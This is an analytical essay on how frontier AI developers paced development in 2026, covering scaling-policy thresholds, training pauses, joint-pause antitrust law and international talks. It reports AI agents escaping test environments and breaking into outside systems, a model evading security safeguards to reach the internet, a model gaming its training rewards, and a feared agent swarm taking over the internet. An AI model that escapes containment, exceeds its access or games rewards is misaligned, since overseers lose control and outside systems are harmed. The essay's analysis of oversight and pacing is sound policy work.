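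One criterion is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

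Anthropic also excludes a case that others might count, in which AI tools double the speed of research but shortages of other inputs slow it by the same amount, so overall progress stays constant. It does so because it wants the threshold to mark the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. That choice is defensible, but it means AI could be doing a large share of the research without the threshold being met.

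### The declaration of November 2026

In the weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through three versions of the company's investor filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

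The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from that report's figures, according to Zinner. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

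As Zinner explains, declaring early has an advantage because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which were among the evidence it removed from METR's public assessment. The filing also does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

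Two days after the declaration, Zinner could find no separate notice of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a competitor who watched only those would have missed it. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, and that risk may have done more to prompt the declaration than anything in the scaling policy.

The declaration concerned Anthropic's own progress, so it did not settle whether Appendix A required a delay. That also depended on competitors, and on whether Anthropic had a highly capable model or was about to have one. The day before the declaration, the company had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, judging with some uncertainty that it did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because the report is about a single model and the declaration is about where the research is heading. But the appendix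 refers to models, and the policy does not explain how to apply it when a trend meets the threshold.

Even if the expected models count, Anthropic would have found it hard to show that no competitor was close, because OpenAI had reached its own highest threshold for cybersecurity two months earlier. There was also no strong evidence that every close competitor could contain catastrophic risk, given that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer and its programme of outside assessment had barely begun. So neither of the situations requiring a delay probably applied. If a rival had a better safeguard, Anthropic could still have been obliged to try to match it, but not to stop.

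Meeting the threshold activated Anthropic's own plan for automated research, including the security projects, the logging of development work and the checks on its models' behaviour. It also brought Anthropic closer to having to submit heavily redacted risk reports to outside review. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the start of training for its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from its frontier teams to safety work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making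 future models more capable.

Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and he presented these measures as voluntary steps towards the laws he wants. They are an example of the discretionary caution that version 3.1 allows. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters and notes that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes to make compulsory. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate for a technology that may soon improve itself.

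The old policy would have required more of Anthropic. Since March 2025, it had included a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Once Anthropic had such a model, it would have had to have the required safeguards ready, stop, or invoke its escape clause and press the US government to act. Under version 3.4, Anthropic decided whether to delay, for how long, and how much improvement was enough to resume.

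## What did the training pauses and public appeals of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after their AI agents broke into outside computer systems. By mid-September, the leaders of four rival developers had publicly backed slower progress. The pauses look more like two companies responding to similar accidents than one matching the other, and only OpenAI's was clearly linked to a scaling policy.

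### Anthropic's offer in June

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI systems may eventually design their own successors without human help. It reported that Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code being added to the company's systems. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that safety research and public institutions could keep up.

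Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other companies at or near the frontier did so too and developers could verify that others around the world had really stopped. This resembles a promise to pause if others pause, but it is weaker because Anthropic stated only an expectation and the means of verification did not exist.

Other requirements for a joint pause were also missing. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic noted that one company could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mainly change which company led.

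No rival took up Anthropic's offer. The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when asked whether they would join. A few days later, according to The Decoder, OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI now both thought somebody should be able to slow the industry, though neither had agreed to slow its own work.

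### The employees' statement in July

The following month, employees of the leading companies jointly appealed to the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement lists 1,171 signatories, and SmarterX, an AI education company, later put the number above 1,300. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

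The signatories did not promise to stop anything or ask their employers to. The reason given in their statement is that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI had stopped some of its training without waiting for an agreement.

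### What the companies paused

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also broke into four other services. The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

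OpenAI announced its training pause on 18 August. Anthropic described its own on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial and reward.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training it paused | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Reinforcement learning on unreleased models in higher-risk environments |
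| Other work it paused | Many research tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models |
| Length | Two weeks for the models intended for release; the largest run and many research tasks were still on hold on 18 August | "Several weeks" for most of the training; some environments were still on hold on 31 August |
| Stated reason | Time to improve security and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Time to improve monitoring and containment after the incidents involving Claude |

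Neither company stopped developing AI. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August. This shows how much research continued alongside the pause, but not that the pause was meaningless, because small experiments may need little computing power.

OpenAI says its stricter security involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use being monitored. In their statements, neither company says how much training it gave up, so the two pauses are hard to compare.

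### Did an earlier promise require the pauses?

OpenAI's pause followed partly from its scaling policy. The restrictions on Astra came from the Preparedness Framework, but the two-week pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and the company also cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down. OpenAI might well have held back some work without the framework, since it had already stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters immediately after the attack and before its finding about Astra.

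Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outstripping safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Experience with real models may well improve the rules, but a rival cannot be sure that OpenAI's next model will face the same requirement to stop.

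One of OpenAI's new rules is a small conditional pause commitment. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This trigger is much more specific than most in scaling policies, and the default is to pause when staff are unsure. However, the pause covers only the activity that set off the alarm, not the development of a model as a whole.

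In its statement, Anthropic describes its actions as pacing within one company, meaning decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. It says pacing across the industry requires coordination with government. The statement doesn't cite Anthropic's scaling policy or its June offer as a reason for pausing. Appendix A of the policy doesn't require a delay when a model breaks into other systems, and the June offer depended on a verified pause by others.

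### Why did the two pauses come so close together?

Anthropic may not have been matching OpenAI's conduct when it paused training. It disclosed its pause 13 days after OpenAI did, but the pauses may not have begun in that order. Most of Anthropic's training had resumed by 31 August, after a pause of "several weeks". If that means at least three, the pause had started by about 10 August, more than a week before OpenAI's announcement.

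On that timing, some of Anthropic's training was already on hold when the company said publicly on 14 August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. This was consistent because Anthropic had paused particular environments, not whole models. But outsiders could not see that it had paused anything. A week later, in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, the technology journalist Heath (2026) was still asking what would make the company do so. He suggested that its safety work might be ahead of OpenAI's, that its models might be less capable, or that it might have seen warning signs it had not discussed.

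Anthropic could still have been reacting to OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that it had restricted work on Astra. However, Anthropic's statement ties resuming training to manual reviews and better monitoring, not to OpenAI's actions. A company matching a rival's pause would have had reason to watch for the rival to resume.

A common cause explains the timing better. Both companies had found that their agents would attack real systems, and both paused the kinds of training and testing where that could happen again. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in thinking at AI companies (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

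Anthropic had also slowed parts of its work before the summer for its own reasons. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after finding that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and during that time it flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the same period.

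The common shock does not explain why only two companies disclosed training pauses. Axios reported in August that every major AI company had disclosed recent cyber incidents, but by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pauses, according to Nolan. The other companies' incidents may have been less serious, or those companies may have paused work without announcing it, as Anthropic did at first.

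OpenAI probably influenced Anthropic mainly by sharing information. Its disclosure showed that a model could break out of a sealed test environment and prompted the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. This is close to the original hope that a company could persuade others by sharing evidence of danger, but the evidence came from an accident rather than a test that triggered a promised pause.

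Staff pressure may have contributed to the pauses, especially at OpenAI, where several senior employees who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. Some people in the industry also credited the July statement, although it asked the US government to support coordination and did not ask the companies to stop any training.

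Fear of regulation and concern for reputation better explain why the companies publicised their pauses. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares. But a pause cannot impress officials or investors who don't know about it, and Anthropic's was mostly over when it became public.

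The share offerings could also have discouraged a pause. Heath thought investors would have reacted strongly to OpenAI's slowdown if the company had already been publicly traded. A short, partial pause that leaves products on sale avoids much of the risk of such a reaction while still showing concern for safety. This could help explain why both pauses were limited, though not why they began.

Internal records could show whether Anthropic stopped training to match OpenAI. The case for matching would be much stronger if Anthropic's managers cited OpenAI's restraint when they decided to stop, or if they stopped training that Anthropic's own incidents gave them no reason to worry about.

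### Agreement on 12 September

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for more slowdowns. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He said that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards.

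He was writing three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes as making major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI had announced its concerns about Astra less than four weeks before the release. It may have met its own safety requirements in that time, but the restrictions did not keep the model off the market for long.

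In his appeal on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He had seen little sense in earlier proposals for a pause because the models of 2023 had limited ability to act as coherent agents or deceive people, so researchers could learn little from them about such dangers. Current models show both good and bad behaviour in enough detail to study. He argued that an extra year or two of research before AI reached critical levels of ability could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

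His rivals replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence in US Eastern time:

| Time | Response |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes his essay |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, writes "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman agrees "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the direction correct, but says the details need work |

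Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman went further than the other two on practical steps. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

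The pressure was stronger by then than in August. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. Members of Congress wanted to act on AI before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause. Berkowitz points out that endorsing safety may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not choose. Their quick replies fit that explanation but don't rule out sincere concern.

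In the essay, Amodei committed unilaterally only to embedded evaluators. Common limits on the speed of progress would require coordination between companies, and some forms of that coordination would need government support. Even then, he thought American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. The slowdown he proposed therefore depended on both other American companies and Chinese ones.

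### What happened after the agreement

That same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had also held back in the summer after its own safeguards failed.

Altman also said on 12 September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was the real reason, OpenAI gave up a large, early source of money for safety. But companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and this delay did not directly slow any training. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November.

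Both companies also kept releasing more advanced models. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol less than three months after the original GPT-6 Astra.

These releases do not contradict Amodei's proposal. He had written that pacing means taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly described it in August as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. This kind of pacing sets no maximum speed, so a release date cannot show whether a company is keeping to it.

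ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeal with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The contrast is fair, but METR's comparison covers the period since October 2025, most of which came before the essay, so it does not show that Anthropic ignored its own appeal. The finding does show how much Anthropic could slow down and still advance as fast as it had a year or two earlier.

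The clearest change in conduct came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it would delay its next major training run. Unlike the summer's pauses, this delay was not prompted by a security incident, and Anthropic announced it in advance with an approximate end date, so its embedded evaluators could check whether the company had kept its word. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

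OpenAI's response, if it was one, was an essay that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published later that day. It proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports no matching delay at OpenAI as of early December, although only a few days had passed by then.

### Does public agreement change anything?

Critics had questioned Anthropic's motives since June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to the timing of the June appeal, which came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics suspect such warnings are a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier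 while Anthropic keeps racing towards it.

Slowing down could also be good business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that spending billions to build the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a company might welcome a reason to spend less, especially if its rivals did too. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the appeal was an attempt at regulatory capture or a way to influence the election.

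A pause that serves a company's own interests can still be useful, since rivals can rely on it more easily than on one that requires lasting generosity. The lack of binding limits is a more serious problem, because rivals have little basis for planning when a company can stop and restart whenever it likes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

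The reply to the critics is that public agreement changes what each company expects of the others. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Before September, Altman could have favoured a slowdown but doubted that Musk would accept one, and in an assurance game that doubt alone can keep both companies racing.

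Words can do little to remove it, however. Even a firm that intends to race benefits if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to praise restraint in public. The endorsements of 12 September would have appealed to companies whether or not they meant them.

Statements are more convincing when they are awkward for the person making them or are backed by action. Musk sided with a competitor after staying out of earlier appeals. Anthropic let METR examine its work and publish an unwelcome finding, then postponed a training run. These actions give a rival better reason to expect restraint than the essays do, though a rival can infer little from them about what Anthropic would do if a competitor overtook it.

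The agreement also gives employees, officials and journalists a public position to quote when a company speeds up. That could eventually make pacing an industry norm that developers would face consequences for ignoring. So far, the developers have agreed on the word "pacing" but not on how fast is too fast, so nobody could say whether the November releases broke the norm.

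## Can competing developers agree to slow down together?

The leaders of four AI companies backed slower progress in September 2026, but none agreed to stop if another did. If Anthropic's tests show that a model can help make a biological weapon, OpenAI can keep training a similar model until its own tests show the same. Under a joint agreement, a failed test at either company would require both to stop training.

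Suppose three companies are training equally dangerous models, and each company's tests have an independent 60 percent chance of revealing the danger. If each company acts only on its own results, the chance that all three pause is 22 percent. If one failed test stops everyone, that chance rises to 94 percent. But if all three models are safe, and each company's tests have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging its model as dangerous, the joint rule will stop all three needlessly 27 percent of the time.

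A joint agreement needs someone to decide whether a failed test is a real warning, which other models are similar enough that work on them should stop too, and when work can resume. The companies would have to accept those decisions even when their own tests had found nothing wrong.

### One failed test, four arrangements

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for competing developers to pause together. Felstead (2025) describes how it works in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Work resumes only after an investigation, once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

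Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Suppose firm A's model fails while firms B and C are training similar ones:

| Version | What happens at B and C | Antitrust risk in the United States, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | They face public pressure to pause but have promised nothing | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A notifies them, and their contract with A requires them to pause | Considerable |
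| Mutual auditor | An auditor notifies them, and each firm's separate contract with the auditor requires it to pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Legal requirement | The law requires them to pause | None for obeying the law |

Voluntary pausing carries the least legal risk, but it gives competitors little reason to stop. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

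The two contractual versions give B and C a firm obligation, but they also invite disputes. B could argue that its model is not similar to A's, or that A's test was faulty. An auditor that tests every company's models the same way is better placed than A to settle such disputes, because if A has to stop, it would like its rivals to stop too.

### Why a joint pause could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. A joint pause might fall into this group, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

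Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

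A pause becomes legally risky when competitors agree to it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead explains that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. Assisting the other project would require that project's consent, however, and combining this assistance with the decision to stop competing might amount to an illegal agreement to limit output.

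A company can run some antitrust risk even by publicly offering to hold back if its rivals do. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, which published newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only competitor to end a price war. Valassis settled. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to pause if others did. Its statement was about safety rather than prices, but it was similarly conditional.

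This creates a conflict between making a pause believable and making it legal. A rival wants a firm commitment, prompt notice of dangerous results, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead notes that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

Similarly, Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Like AI developers in a joint pause, the companies had held back a technology rather than fixed prices.

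European law allows some agreements that restrict competition if they promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition. In 1999, the European Commission let washing machine manufacturers agree to stop making their least efficient models, because buyers would save electricity and pollution would fall. AI developers could argue that avoiding a catastrophe also benefits consumers. They would find it harder to use the EU's exemption for joint research, because one of its intended benefits is "a quicker launch" of new products.

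### Exceptions, clearances and the events of 2026

American companies can ask the Department of Justice or the FTC in advance whether it would object to a joint project. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that a reply often takes months, and that federal approval does not prevent lawsuits by customers or states. A separate law protects joint research that companies register with the government, but it is poorly suited to urgent, informal cooperation.

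The two agencies also scrapped their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On 23 February 2026, according to the American Action Forum, they began asking the public what should replace them. The think tank CEI asked for an explicit safe harbour, a category of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge, for work on AI safety and security. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, proposed safe harbours for groups with a combined market share below 20 percent, or 25 percent for research. A group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably exceed both limits.

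Congress has solved a similar problem before. In 2014, the antitrust agencies said that competition law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress made that protection law the following year. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would do something similar for AI and also cover coordinated delays. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before a delay and, if challenged, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce specified dangers. People who helped develop the idea endorsed the bill in Just Security.

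In September, Amodei asked for government support for forms of coordination that he called "legally challenging". Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption from competition law (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

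On 18 September, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs will need more evidence than the public endorsements of 12 September, because American courts do not treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof of an agreement. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

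Most specialists seem to want clearer guidance rather than a new antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts published in November, the most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety work but that guidance would help. One expert thought the agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety at all, because they could then do the same for many other social goals. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

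That is probably right for much of what the companies might do together. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum share some safety information. But lawyers have made companies cautious even about this kind of cooperation. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that concerns about competition law had kept members from discussing how to stop foreign companies from copying their models. A binding agreement to stop training would be much riskier legally than that discussion.

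### What would the companies have to measure?

A legal agreement would still need a limit that every company could check:

| What the agreement limits | How others could check | How a company could still pull ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Release of new models | Watch what companies sell | Use unreleased models for its own research |
| Computing power used in training | Inspect data-centre records | Find more efficient methods |
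| Scores on tests of ability | Have one auditor test every company's models | Improve abilities that the tests miss |
| Use of AI to do research | Inspect logs of the work | Describe the work as something else |

Computing power is the easiest of these to express as a number, but it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An agreement that applied only above that level would not have covered those models.

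Any fixed limit would also loosen over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after.

Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of the computing power behind Claude had typically been too high. A rival that relied on those estimates would have misjudged how Anthropic was making progress. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting the total computing power a company uses for research might slow it more than limiting individual training runs.

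Direct tests of ability avoid this problem but are less precise. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was too uncertain for enforcing a limit of twice the earlier rate.

The tests would also have to cover unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange in 2025 covered only released ones, so neither company learned from it what the other was building. Fudenberg and Koh showed that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators could reveal much of that progress if every company in the agreement let them in and the evaluators used the same tests at each one.

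However, an auditor that gave B all of A's results could breach competition law, which restricts the exchange of commercially sensitive information. The results might also lead B to take more risks if they showed that A was close behind. The auditor could avoid much of this by telling B only that another company's model had failed a test and that B must pause.

### What the White House accord requires

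The closest thing to a joint agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a deliberately light one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

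Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised it as "tremendous self-policing". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. The published accounts mention no shared threshold, no limit on the speed of development and no requirement that one company stop if another's model fails a test.

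The signatories disagreed about how much it had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Even so, the accord could make a later agreement easier. Six competitors have now accepted outside evaluation in principle, including Meta and Nvidia, which had not joined the chief executives' appeals of 12 September. They agreed at the government's invitation, and an agreement to accept audits is much easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to delay products. But the companies can interpret "outside evaluators" as they like, and OpenAI has so far offered only a limited pilot.

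### Developers outside the agreement

No Chinese company signed the accord. Meserole told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but now led by four to six. If American developers were five months ahead and stopped completely, Chinese developers advancing at the current rate would catch up in five months. If the Americans continued at half speed, catching up would take ten months.

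Some Chinese progress depends on American progress, although the calculation assumes that none does. Several Chinese companies use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI built its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If American companies held back their best models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Just Security points out that the American companies would have to do this together, since a Chinese company needs access to only one of several similar models.

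Open-weight models are harder to control, because anyone can download and alter them and nobody can recall them. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. A joint pause could delay the next dangerous ability, but it would do nothing about the abilities of models that people can already download.

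Amodei has described three levels of possible agreement with China, from easiest to hardest, according to ABC News. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Or they could set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

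The talks of autumn 2026 achieved much less. In September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control.

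Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Amodei considers this kind of narrow rule the most achievable, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Neither country has agreed to test models before release or to limit how fast its companies develop them. A channel for reporting incidents might still help build trust, because each government could learn about an accident from the other instead of from rumours.

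### A safety agreement or a cartel?

Critics of joint pacing say it would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To a safety researcher, that assurance is what makes a joint pause possible, but a competition lawyer may see it as companies agreeing not to compete with one another.

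Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they also propose ways to organise safety talks. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts similarly said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants any safe harbour to depend on market power, and argues in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that legal uncertainty already hurts start-ups most. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a stake in the outcome.

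A pause alone would work poorly as a cartel, however, because companies that restrict their output can keep prices high only if others cannot supply their customers. If the leading AI companies stopped while start-ups and Chinese developers carried on, the leaders would be helping their competitors catch up. The cartel charge is more convincing when the leaders also ask for rules that outsiders would struggle to meet, such as audits that only a large company can afford. That combination made Ferguson suspicious.

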